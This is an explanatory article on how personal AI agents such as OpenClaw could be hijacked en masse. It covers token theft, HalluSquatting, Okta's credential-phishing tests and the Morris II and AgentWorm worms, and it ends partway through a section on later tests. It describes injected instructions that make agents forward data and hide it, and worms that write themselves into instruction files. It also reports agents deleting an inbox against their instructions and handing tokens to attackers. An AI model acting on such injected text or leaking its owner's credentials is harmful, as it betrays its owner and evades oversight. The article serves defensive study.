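# Personal AI agents as botnets: mass hijacking, long-lived credentials and token rotation

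## What personal agents, botnets and access tokens are

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for one person across mail, files, messaging and other online services, often running day and night. A language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. The agent must also hold the passwords, keys or tokens that let it use these services as its owner. A botnet is a set of compromised machines or accounts, often many thousands, that one attacker can direct together. Botnets have mostly consisted of home computers, routers and cameras, whose owners lose some bandwidth and may never notice. A botnet of personal agents would consist of programs that can already read their owners' mail and write in their names.

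### OpenClaw, a personal agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computer or on a rented server. It came out in November 2025 and was formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

The owner talks to the agent in a chat app. A process called the Gateway runs continuously and, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, holds the connections to all the messaging channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. When a message comes in, the Gateway identifies which conversation it belongs to, and OpenClaw assembles a long text for the language model. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, this text contains the conversation, a base prompt, a short list of the agent's skills and its instruction files. The owner chooses the model. If it is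 a commercial one, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, OpenClaw sends the text from the owner's machine to that company's servers.

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call. The model writes out a call, OpenClaw runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The built-in tools listed in OpenClaw's *Overview* run commands on the computer, read and change files, fetch web pages, operate a browser, send messages and schedule later work. Owners can switch tools off, and many would be wise to, because little else prevents a call from running. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on OpenClaw, found that the default settings require no authorisation for a tool call beyond the model's own reasoning. OpenClaw's developers have defended the lack of approval prompts as a deliberate choice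 for a machine with one trusted user.

The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw keeps the agent's character and knowledge in text files. The standard template for the agent's instructions, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, includes the lines "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the folder that holds the files. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, and USER.md the owner's preferences. OpenClaw loads all three at the start of every session. The folder also holds the agent's memory, as one log per day and an optional file of lasting facts.

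Zhang and colleagues rank these texts by their authority with the model, with instruction files first, skills second and memory last. The software does not enforce this ranking, and OpenClaw does not check who wrote a line before loading it. A sentence added to AGENTS.md therefore works like a standing instruction from the owner each time the agent starts, until somebody deletes it.

The agent also acts when nobody has messaged it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first set-up creates a scheduled job called the "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes by default. An agent that acts on its own can cause harm even without an attacker. KrebsOnSecurity recounts how Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to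 the computer.

Owners can give the agent new abilities by adding skills, which are packages of instructions or code. Any user can publish a skill on ClawHub, the public registry, and Zhang and colleagues report that an automated malware scan is the only mandatory check. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises treating other people's skills as untrusted code and reading them before enabling them. When a skill needs a key for an outside service, OpenClaw places the key in the running program for the length of the agent's turn.

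As a result, many credentials end up in one place. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists WhatsApp log-in data, bot tokens for Telegram and Discord, Slack tokens, keys for the language model, and tokens for other services the owner has connected. Most are stored in settings files and databases under a single folder in the owner's home directory. Early in 2026, Auth0 objected in *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* that OpenClaw kept every API key in one plain-text file that every skill could read. Auth0 sells log-in systems and so has an interest in the matter, but the objection was fair. OpenClaw's developers have since moved many log-ins into databases, but still recommend full-disk encryption and strict file permissions for the folder.

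### Prompt injection

Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise new mail every morning. A stranger sends a message that looks like a delivery notice. Near the bottom is an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address and leave the message out of the summary. The agent forwards the invoices, and the owner sees nothing odd in the summary.

Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text, and any part of that text can influence what the model writes next. OpenClaw puts markers around outside material to label it as untrusted, but the markers are also text, so they protect the agent only to the extent that the model follows them.

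Limiting who may write to the agent does not close this route, because web pages, attachments and shared documents can all carry instructions, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*. OpenClaw can handle each incoming Gmail message in a separate conversation, but the agent that reads it keeps all its tools, so the developers advise passing untrusted mail to a second agent with tighter restrictions. The morning mail summary has all three features that, according to Simon Willison, a software developer quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, together expose an agent to theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send things out.

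How often an injection succeeds depends on the model and on the attacker's persistence. OpenClaw's developers cite a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attack attempts, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro; newer models have since replaced both. They also cite published success rates above 80% against the best defences once human attackers had adapted to them. Even at the 0.5% rate, an attacker who can write to 100,000 agents at almost no cost would succeed against 500 of them, if that rate carried over to bulk mail.

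### Botnets and the example of Mirai

A botnet operator needs to recruit machines, control them and profit from them. An attacker who had hijacked five hundred agents would still need a way to give them orders and something to gain from doing so. Mirai, a botnet that took large websites offline in the autumn of 2016, met all three needs with simple means. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its history from seven months of network measurements in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

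Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, and when another device answered, it tried to log in with ten username-and-password pairs from a built-in list of 62. Many owners and manufacturers had left the default passwords in place. After a successful login, the infected device reported the new device to a server, and a separate program installed the malware on it. The new device then began searching for others. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. It later settled at 200,000 to 300,000, with a peak of about 600,000.

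Each infected device received orders from a command-and-control server, the machine an attacker uses to direct compromised devices. The internet company Akamai ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded some 64,000 commands, which Antonakakis and colleagues reduced to 15,194 separate attacks. Most were floods of traffic, in which thousands of devices contact one target at once until it can no longer respond to anyone. An early flood against the KrebsOnSecurity site exceeded 600 gigabits per second.

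Mirai's creators made money in several ways. Two of them had founded a company that sold protection against such floods, as KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported when they pleaded guilty. According to Dark Reading (2017), two of the three operators also admitted renting out a botnet for click fraud, in which machines pretend to be people clicking on advertisements. The US Justice Department said those two infected more than 100,000 devices between December 2016 and February 2017. By then Mirai's source code was public and other criminals were running their own variants.

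Personal agents resemble the devices Mirai infected in several ways. Mirai needed no sophisticated break-in because a handful of manufacturers had sold huge numbers of devices with the same weak defaults. OpenClaw installations also share their software and, unless the owner changes them, their settings. The differences mostly favour the attacker. A hijacked camera provides little besides bandwidth, whereas an agent has access to its owner's accounts. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, though the camera could be infected again. Restarting an agent reloads its instruction files, including anything an attacker has managed to write there.

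Hijacked agents, however, are less reliable for an attacker than hijacked cameras. Mirai's log-in attempts had the same result on every device of a given type, but a language model may follow an injected instruction one day and not the next.

### What happens when the user clicks "Allow"

An agent could use its owner's passwords, but most large services offer a better arrangement, delegated access, under a standard called OAuth. The user permits a program to do certain things in an account and never gives it the password. OpenClaw's *OAuth* documents the steps for connecting a ChatGPT account, and access to mail or a calendar follows much the same pattern:

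1. OpenClaw generates a random secret and opens the provider's sign-in page in the owner's browser. The request contains a scrambled form of the secret and a list of the permissions OpenClaw wants.
2. The owner signs in on the provider's page and clicks "Allow".
3. The provider sends the browser back to OpenClaw with a one-time code.
4. OpenClaw returns the code together with the original secret. The provider checks that the secret matches the scrambled form, so that someone who intercepted the code alone could do nothing with it, and issues two credentials: an access token and a refresh token.
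5. OpenClaw stores both tokens with an expiry time and shows the access token to the service with each request. Once the access token has expired, OpenClaw exchanges the refresh token for a new one.

The owner takes part only in step 2. Step 5 runs automatically, perhaps for months, which makes delegated access convenient for an agent that works at night. It also makes the refresh token more valuable to a thief than the access token. An access token is usually short-lived, but a thief with the refresh token can keep obtaining new ones unless the provider has tied it to a particular key or device, or notices the theft. The random secret from step 1 doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the code in transit. Some providers replace the refresh token each time a program uses it, which is called refresh-token rotation. OpenClaw's developers mention rotation chiefly as a nuisance, because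 two programs that share a log-in can log each other out.

A token's scope is the list of permissions it carries. A mail provider can make reading and sending separate permissions, and its servers will refuse a request to send mail if the token permits only reading. The ChatGPT connection asks for the owner's identity, profile and email address, plus "offline access", which is the request for a refresh token. Scopes tend to be coarse, so a token that can read mail can generally read all of it, including password-reset messages from other services.

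An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed secret that identifies the program to a service. The user creates it once on the service's settings page and pastes it into the agent, and it usually works until someone cancels it. It needs no sign-in or renewal, so the service has no regular occasion to check whether the holder is still the right one. Some services let the user limit what a key can do, but many keys give access to everything the service offers to programs, and the owner is often billed for the use.

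A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser after a user logs in, so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. An agent that operates a browser may have access to these cookies. Anyone who copies one can use the site as that user without entering a password or second factor. They can normally do anything the user can do there, because the cookie has no list of permissions to limit it.

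### What an attacker may hold

An attacker who targets a personal agent may gain control of its behaviour, control of the computer it runs on, or a copy of its credentials. These three outcomes differ in what the attacker can do and in what the owner must do to end the attack, though news reports tend to call all of them "hacking the agent".

An attacker controls an agent's behaviour when text they wrote steers what it does, as with the delivery notice. The attacker can act only through the agent, using the tools the owner has left switched on, and the model may refuse. This control may end with the conversation, but if the agent copies the text into an instruction file, the control lasts until someone removes the text from the file.

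Control of the computer means that the attacker can run programs or change files on it, for instance through malware. The model's refusals then offer no protection. OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who can change its settings folder as a trusted operator, so the program does not defend against an intruder with that access. The intruder can rewrite the agent's instructions, read documents that the agent never touched, and take the stored credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said an intruder could take credentials from OpenClaw's older storage, which kept tokens and keys in unencrypted files. To remove the attacker, the owner has to clean the machine or reinstall its operating system.

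An attacker who copies the agent's credentials can use them from another computer, without the agent. The service accepts the attacker's requests because the token is genuine. Tool restrictions and approval prompts don't prevent this, since they apply only to the agent on the owner's machine. The service's own limits still apply, especially the token's scope and lifetime. Wiping the owner's computer doesn't disable the copy, so the owner has to cancel the credential at each service, which is called revocation.

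An attacker who controls an agent's behaviour may also gain control of the computer and the credentials stored on it. An agent that runs commands without asking will run them for whoever steers it, so an attacker can take over the computer in a single conversation. OpenClaw's developers also warn that an agent with file or command tools can read any plain-text credential left where it has access, even if the program hides that credential elsewhere. Access to credentials can likewise lead to control of the agent's behaviour. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, told readers on X that a misconfigured OpenClaw control page, open to the internet, reveals every credential the agent uses. KrebsOnSecurity reports O'Reilly as saying that an attacker with that access could write to the owner's contacts and change the messages the owner receives through the agent.

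Designers can keep some credentials away from the model. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which customers store keys in a vault that the model can't access. The software company Notion uses it to let agents upload files without giving the model an API token. Someone who hijacked such an agent could misuse the upload tool while they controlled the agent, but they wouldn't get a token they could use later.

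An attacker with ten thousand copied refresh tokens can read or send mail from ten thousand accounts on one machine. Mirai's operators needed software on each victim's device to receive commands, but this attacker doesn't, so there is no command channel to the victims' computers for a defender to find and block. Those accounts would fit the definition of a botnet as well as Mirai's cameras did, even though the attacker hadn't hijacked any agents.

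## Experiments on hijacking many agents at once

To hijack thousands of agents, an attacker must first get them to read malicious text. The attacker can send it to each victim in an email or calendar invitation, or publish it somewhere and wait for agents to fetch it.

Sending an agent a malicious message can work well against a single victim. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes tests by the security company Varonis, in which an agent coped badly with messages that seemed to come from a trusted colleague, but inspected a suspicious OAuth request and stopped before granting access. To repeat such an attack on a large scale, an attacker needs an address for every victim and a message that gets past many different mail filters. Some agents, such as coding assistants, have no inbox. A coding assistant writes and runs programs for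 a developer, and mostly reads what the developer asks it to fetch.

Publishing a poisoned page requires no addresses, but *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback. Hardly any agent will visit a page on the attacker's own website, and the pages that many agents visit belong to other people, so the attacker would have to break into them first. The team, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit, found a way around this in July 2026. Language models often invent names for things they are asked to fetch, and an attacker can register an invented name before anyone asks for it. The team calls the technique HalluSquatting, from "hallucination", meaning a model's invention, and "squatting", meaning the registration of a name that people expect to belong to someone else.

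### Wrong addresses for new projects

GitHub, a site where developers share code, gives each project (a "repository") an address made up of the owner's account name and the project's name. Developers tend to remember only the project's name, so when they ask a coding assistant to download it, the model has to supply the owner's. An old project's address probably appeared many times in the model's training data, but for a newer project the model often writes a plausible but wrong address. If nobody has registered the account name in that address, an attacker can register it and upload a copy of the project with their own instructions added.

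Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of ten recent, popular projects and five old ones, repeating each request 100 times per model. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never named the right owner. The paper's abstract gives the rate as "up to 85%" for repositories, and SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* repeats that figure, but many of the detailed results are higher.

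These percentages overstate what an attacker could use, because many of the wrong addresses contained account names that already belonged to strangers. For recent projects, the models gave an address that anyone could have registered in 27% of answers, ranging from about 3% to 58% by project.

The free addresses were also predictable. Models from different companies often made the same guess, and for two of the ten projects all six models produced the same free address. Registering the best candidate for a project would have caught between 9% and 35% of the wrong answers, depending on the project. Some guesses follow such a simple pattern that an attacker could work them out without querying a model.

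A coding assistant can avoid giving a wrong address by searching the web for it. In tests on Cursor CLI, an assistant that runs in a terminal, 93% of addresses were right when it searched first, compared with 1% when it didn't. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. For one project, Gemini 3 Flash nearly always searched when told to "clone" it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print a command instead, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and Gemini in 10%.

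Updates to the assistant changed the results as well. With Gemini 3 Flash, the error rate for the plainest request fell from at least 65% in a January 2026 version of Cursor CLI to under 6% in an April version, although another wording still produced errors in 90% of runs. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested and may know the ten projects, but assistants will still need to search for projects that appear after their models were trained.

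### Wrong names for skills

Skills have a similar weakness. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, held more than 56,000 skills at the time of the study. Each has a title for people to read and a separate registered name. An owner typically asks the agent to install a skill by its title, and the model converts the title into a registered name. The model sometimes gets the name wrong, either because it drops a word or because the developer chose a registered name so unlike the title that the model can't guess it.

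Spira and colleagues first tested the second-most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, which had 212,000 installs. They asked OpenClaw to install it ten times with each of four models. None of the 40 attempts reached the right skill, and 38 produced the same unregistered name. They then tested 14 skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 127 of 140 attempts (91%) led to names that an attacker could have registered. For several skills, the figure was 100%. They chose these 14 because their names either contained a word that models tend to drop or didn't match their titles, so the 91% applies to skills with such names, not to ClawHub as a whole.

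Part of the cause was ClawHub's own installation guide, which the agent loads with every install request. The guide repeats some words so often that models appear to treat them as filler. When the team gave the guide directly to six models, 80% of answers contained the wrong name. After the team reworded the guide, that fell to 28%, although Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong name every time with both versions.

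### From a wrong name to a hijacked computer

A wrong name harms the user only if the agent obeys what it finds there. To test whether agents would, the team registered some of the names and published harmless copies of the original projects and skills. After an agent fetched a copy, the team replaced it with a harmful version on their own test machine. Some versions told the agent to misuse its tools, for example by sending the conversation to the researchers' server. Others contained a program for the agent to run. On coding assistants, the program collected stored API keys, which the team had faked, and on personal assistants it gave an outsider control of the computer.

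The table gives the results for all nine applications. Where the team tested several models or kinds of attack, it shows the range.

| Application | Type | Trials per test | Fetched the planted copy | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Coding | 20 | 35% | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | Coding | 20 | 85% | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Coding | 20 | 50% | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | Coding | 20 | 100% | 65% |
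| Copilot Chat | Coding | 20 | 35% | 35% |
| Cline | Coding | 20 | 55% | 45% |
| OpenClaw | Personal | 10 | 80–100% | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | Personal | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Personal | 10 | 100% | 100% |

ZeroClaw and NanoClaw are smaller relatives of OpenClaw that can use the same skills. GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest OpenClaw figure. It was the only model that fully read the program before running it, and it sometimes refused. No coding assistant refused because of what the planted files contained, even when the malicious instructions were crude. Some assistants read the files only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

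The individual percentages are rough because each test had only 10 or 20 trials. All the coding trials used one project, for which most of the models produced the same wrong address, so the rates would probably be lower for other projects.

The public copies were harmless, so GitHub's and ClawHub's malware checks had nothing malicious to detect. Spira and colleagues point out that other researchers have evaded such scanners with simple tricks and have found many malicious skills on ClawHub. A harmful copy would therefore probably get through, but nobody has tested this with this attack.

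The team also did not build a botnet, so its likely size must be inferred from how many people ask an agent for a given project or skill, how often the agent goes to the attacker's copy, and how often the attack then succeeds. The experiments measured the last two. The first is unknown because download counts include people who found the right page themselves. If nobody reported the copy in the meantime, the measured rates for the project in the table would give the attacker 2,000 to 6,500 computers if 10,000 people asked coding assistants for it, or 40 to 130 if 200 people asked.

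### Agents that fetched unclaimed names in the field

Agents outside the laboratory have also fetched such names. Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* a software package name that a language model had invented. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install the package, because people had copied and translated skill files without checking whether it existed. Eriksen registered an empty package under that name and began to see downloads, some from agents.

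A larger experiment in the summer of 2026 used llms.txt files, which websites publish to help AI agents navigate them. Researchers examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large companies and technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. AI models may have invented some of these names, and others may have been typing errors or abandoned projects. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server.

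The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen others followed. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) adds that the packages recorded which program had started each installation, and that these programs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Because these were real agents in companies that had not agreed to a test, this is better evidence than any laboratory trial that an attack can work by waiting for agents to fetch it. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. A few dozen machines would also make a very small botnet, though the researchers had registered only a handful of names.

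Criminals have also begun to use names invented by AI models, so far against people. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting" when the names are web addresses. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports two cases in which attackers registered domains that models had invented, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's.

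Prompt injections still seem rare, at least in files written for agents. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found them in only a few of 584,107 such files. But an attacker who registers an unclaimed name doesn't need a prompt injection. In the summer experiment, the agents followed ordinary installation instructions in the files.

### How far such a botnet would differ from Mirai

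Spira and colleagues present the agentic botnet as a new kind of botnet. According to SecurityWeek, botnets such as Mirai rely on software flaws or weak security and spread from one device to the next. An agentic botnet would instead recruit through prompt injection, which firewalls don't stop, and could include almost any kind of device.

The point about firewalls holds for recruitment. Mirai had to connect to a device from outside, which a firewall can block, whereas an agent fetches the attacker's files itself. But once installed, the bot is ordinary malware that no longer needs the language model, and fixing or replacing the model would not remove it. The bot still has to contact its command-and-control server, so antivirus software and network monitoring have their usual chance of catching it.

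The claim that the new botnet wouldn't depend on weak security is less convincing. Mirai exploited default passwords, and HalluSquatting exploits assistants that by default fetch an address without checking it and run what they find. The April version of Cursor CLI also shows how much an update can help, and coding assistants are much easier to update than cameras.

A language model can adapt an installation to the computer it is running on, so a botnet with a wider range of devices is plausible. The trials can't confirm this because they ran on the researchers' own equipment.

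The attack does not spread from device to device, which helps defenders. Mirai grew quickly because every new bot scanned for more victims. A planted repository gains victims only as fast as people ask for the project, and it stops gaining them when GitHub deletes it. An attacker could combine the technique with a self-copying attack, but Spira and colleagues did not test that.

The computers would be worth more to an attacker than the cameras Mirai infected, because developers' machines often hold keys to their employers' systems. In the coding trials, the program collected the fake keys and sent them out.

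### Proposed fixes and the vendors' responses

Spira and colleagues' first proposed fix is to make assistants search before they fetch anything. The evidence supports this for GitHub projects, although one project that shared its name with something else still caused errors in about half of the runs with a search. Searching is less reliable on ClawHub because of how its search ranks results. In the three cases the team examined, a planted skill with a well-written English description ranked first, and the real one, documented in Chinese, wasn't in the top ten. An agent would have to check who published a skill as well as whether it exists.

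They also suggest stricter naming rules, such as a ban on reusing an existing project's name under another account. GitHub is unlikely to accept this, since developers routinely keep copies of each other's projects under the same name. Even if ClawHub adopted strict rules, agents could often get around them, because most programs for loading skills accept the address of any code repository as a source (*Skills registry threat models*, 2026).

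The third proposal is defensive registration, in which the platform itself reserves the wrong names that models are likely to produce and redirects them to the real project. This looks fairly practical, because of the 1,616 different addresses that the models produced for the ten recent projects, only 18 were both available and produced by two or more models. Reserving a few names for each popular project would remove the attacker's best targets, although the platform would have to keep up with new projects.

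Most vendors did not regard the problem as theirs. GitHub said that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour. Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI said the report fell outside their bug bounty programmes, Google passed it to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. OpenClaw's developers closed the report because their rules treat an installed skill as one the owner has chosen to trust. That reasoning is weak here because the owner had asked for a different skill.

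ClawHub took the report more seriously. In May 2026 it agreed that invented names are a risk, but maintained that its scans would still hinder an attacker. It said it was considering reserved names and a check before installation. Its naming has since changed. OpenClaw's *CLI*, a reference from May, describes installing a skill by its name alone, while a June copy of OpenClaw's *HTTP API* refers to skills by owner and name. By August, OpenClaw's *Namespace claims* described how to ask staff to reserve or transfer a misleading name.

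The study may not have prompted any of this, because in June ClawHub was also dealing with 23 plugins that unrelated accounts had published under its official-looking names, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. Adding the owner to a skill's name will help only if the agent gets the owner right, and the models got the owner wrong in GitHub addresses, which have always included it.

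### Credentials typed into a web form

An attacker who only wants credentials may not need to install anything. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, report tests of OpenClaw at Okta, which sells log-in systems. They set up a website for an imaginary pie business, with an enquiry form that had fields for an email address and other routine details, and told an agent to fill it in. The page contained no request for credentials, but the agent typed everything in its credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens.

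The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers deliberately left out the usual safety restrictions. Its instructions mentioned its access to a tool for managing credentials, and it seems to have treated the credentials stored there as details for the form. Kirk and Daly don't say how many times they ran the test. One of the team told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, that they had "just started playing around with OpenClaw". The result shows that an agent can give away its credentials on an ordinary web page without any attack. It doesn't show how often this happens, and a stronger model would probably do it far less.

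Stronger models did leak credentials in Okta's other tests, but someone had asked for them. In one test, Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account and was instructing an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker asked for a token but told the agent not to show it in the chat, saying this would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token on the computer's screen instead. After a reset cleared the agent's memory of displaying the token, the attacker asked for a screenshot, and the agent posted one in the chat with the token visible. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account on request, then warned that the token was exposed and should be revoked. Claude models refused in many other exchanges, especially after repeated attempts.

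Okta recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. It sells tools for doing this, but the pie-shop test supports the recommendation. A form on a public website costs almost nothing to run, and any number of agents can come across it.

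## Experiments on spread and remote control between agents

A planted repository or web form compromises only agents that visit it. A worm can reach other agents too, because each victim passes the attack on without further work by the attacker, as Mirai's bots did. An ordinary message is enough to spread an attack between AI agents if the agent that reads it both obeys and repeats it.

In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants, in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how it worked. The malicious email contained text meant to override the assistant's rules, along with instructions to repeat the whole text in its output and to do something harmful. The assistants stored received mail and searched it for related messages when drafting new ones. If the search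 returned the malicious email, the assistant copied its text into the draft, along with private details from other mail. The recipient's assistant then stored the new message and could spread it in the same way.

The tests used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised another assistant. Cohen and colleagues called the attack "zero-click" because the recipient didn't have to open anything, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the mail automatically. Morris II affected an assistant only when a search retrieved its text from among thousands of other emails, so it had no lasting control over the assistant.

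### AgentWorm on unmodified OpenClaw

AgentWorm, a worm Zhang and colleagues built in 2026, is much more persistent because it writes itself into AGENTS.md, OpenClaw's instruction file. The team ran several copies of OpenClaw on one machine, each with its own files, and let them communicate only through a simulated group chat. They did not modify OpenClaw. They infected one agent by hand, then left the agents to act on their own.

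An infection has three phases, which the team calls persistence, execution and propagation. In the persistence phase, an infected agent persuades another agent in the chat to add "set-up steps" to its own AGENTS.md. Execution follows at the next restart, when OpenClaw loads the file and that agent carries out the steps as if its owner had written them. Propagation relies on a separate rule in the same file to pass the worm on whenever the agent replies in a shared chat.

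An infected agent could spread the worm by posting a link to a web page that held the instructions, recommending a malicious skill, or putting the instructions directly into a message. The team tested each of these three routes with three payloads, the harmful actions the worm carries out once installed. One collected information about the computer, another wasted computing power, and the third fetched further orders from an address the attacker controlled. The team ran each combination 50 times on each of five language models, for a total of 2,250 trials. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, with eight conversational turns in each, and a trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

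The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall:

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route for every model except Minimax. GLM-5 and Nemotron refused most instructions from web pages and direct messages but followed a skill's set-up instructions about 90% of the time. Because the team lists pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment, the 82% figure is better evidence that agents obey a skill they already have than that they will install one on another agent's recommendation.

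Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed. The success rate against DeepSeek rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three, and against Kimi it rose from 22% to 40%. A worm can retry with almost no effort, so a model that refuses most of the time may still comply eventually.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the worm's success seems to have depended on its payload, although they conclude that the payload made no difference. Across all models and routes, the worm succeeded in 69% of trials when it collected information and 57% when it fetched remote commands. The contrast is clearest for GLM-5, where the rates were 62% and 16% when the worm came by direct message. The payload evidently affected how the more cautious models responded.

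The team restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials. The worm's instructions were still in AGENTS.md at the end of every trial, and the agents carried them out after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

In another 90 trials, the team let the worm pass along a chain of up to five agents. It covered 4.8 steps on average through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A skill or web page stays the same however many agents point to it, but a direct message passes through a language model at each step, and the models gradually softened it, for instance from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion. The restart and chain tests seem to have used only Minimax, the study's default model and the easiest to infect, so the attack would probably work less well on a mix of models. The team's projection for 40,000 agents also depends on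 how many other agents each one meets.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separate program from Nous Research. The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills before installing them and loads their full text only when a task requires it. The scanner blocked every original version of the malicious skills but none of the adapted ones.

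### Carriers, warnings and sandboxes

Kimi wrote the worm into its instruction file in 65% of trials, passed it on in 55%, and carried out the payload in 48%. Some agents therefore spread the worm without running the payload on their own computers, which is possible because the two actions have separate instructions. The model may refuse a suspicious command at start-up but still send a friendly message to a new member of the chat, since that looks harmless. The owner of such an agent has little reason to notice the infection, and a defender who counts only harmful actions will miss it.

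OpenClaw's own limits on commands produced the same effect. The team tested these defences on four of the models, leaving out Nemotron. When they restricted the agent to a short list of read-only commands, or turned off the command tool, the payload never ran. The attack success rate was therefore zero, because the study counts an attack as successful only if all three phases succeed. But the worm still got into AGENTS.md in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the limits, because OpenClaw changes files through a different tool, which the limits don't cover. Agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the limits.

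Many owners rely on written warnings, and the team collected three from guides and templates that OpenClaw users share. Without any warning, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on these four models. This fell to 55% with general advice to be careful with outside content, and to 53% with a rule that messages and web pages are data, not instructions. The most specific warning told the agent never to change its own workspace files on instructions from a message, web page or skill, and the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials. Once the worm is in AGENTS.md, the model reads the warning and the attack in the same file, and it often follows whichever gives more concrete steps.

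OpenClaw can also run all of an agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that it discards after the session. The agent may still be fooled into editing AGENTS.md, but the edit disappears with the sandbox, so the next session starts with the clean file. The attack failed in every trial with this setting. The team ran only five trials per combination of route and payload, but the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so more trials would add little. The team didn't measure how much the sandbox would inconvenience owners. An agent that is supposed to keep a memory must save something between sessions, and a worm might survive in anything it can save.

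Hardly anyone seemed to use these protections. In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw settings files published on GitHub and could read 82 of them. None turned on the sandbox, three limited commands, and 51 required a log-in to reach the agent. A log-in keeps strangers out of the control page but doesn't stop a worm that arrives in a chat the agent has already joined. Published files, many of them templates, may not be typical of private installations. Still, owners have plausible reasons to leave protections off. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approval prompts before giving up on them.

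### Later tests on Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Four of AgentWorm's five models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but none of the five was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models in August on a simpler agent modelled on OpenClaw. An infected agent met a clean one and could send it messages. Both then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. Any newly infected agent went on to meet the next agent. The team used a language model to write many versions of each attack and kept the ones that spread best.

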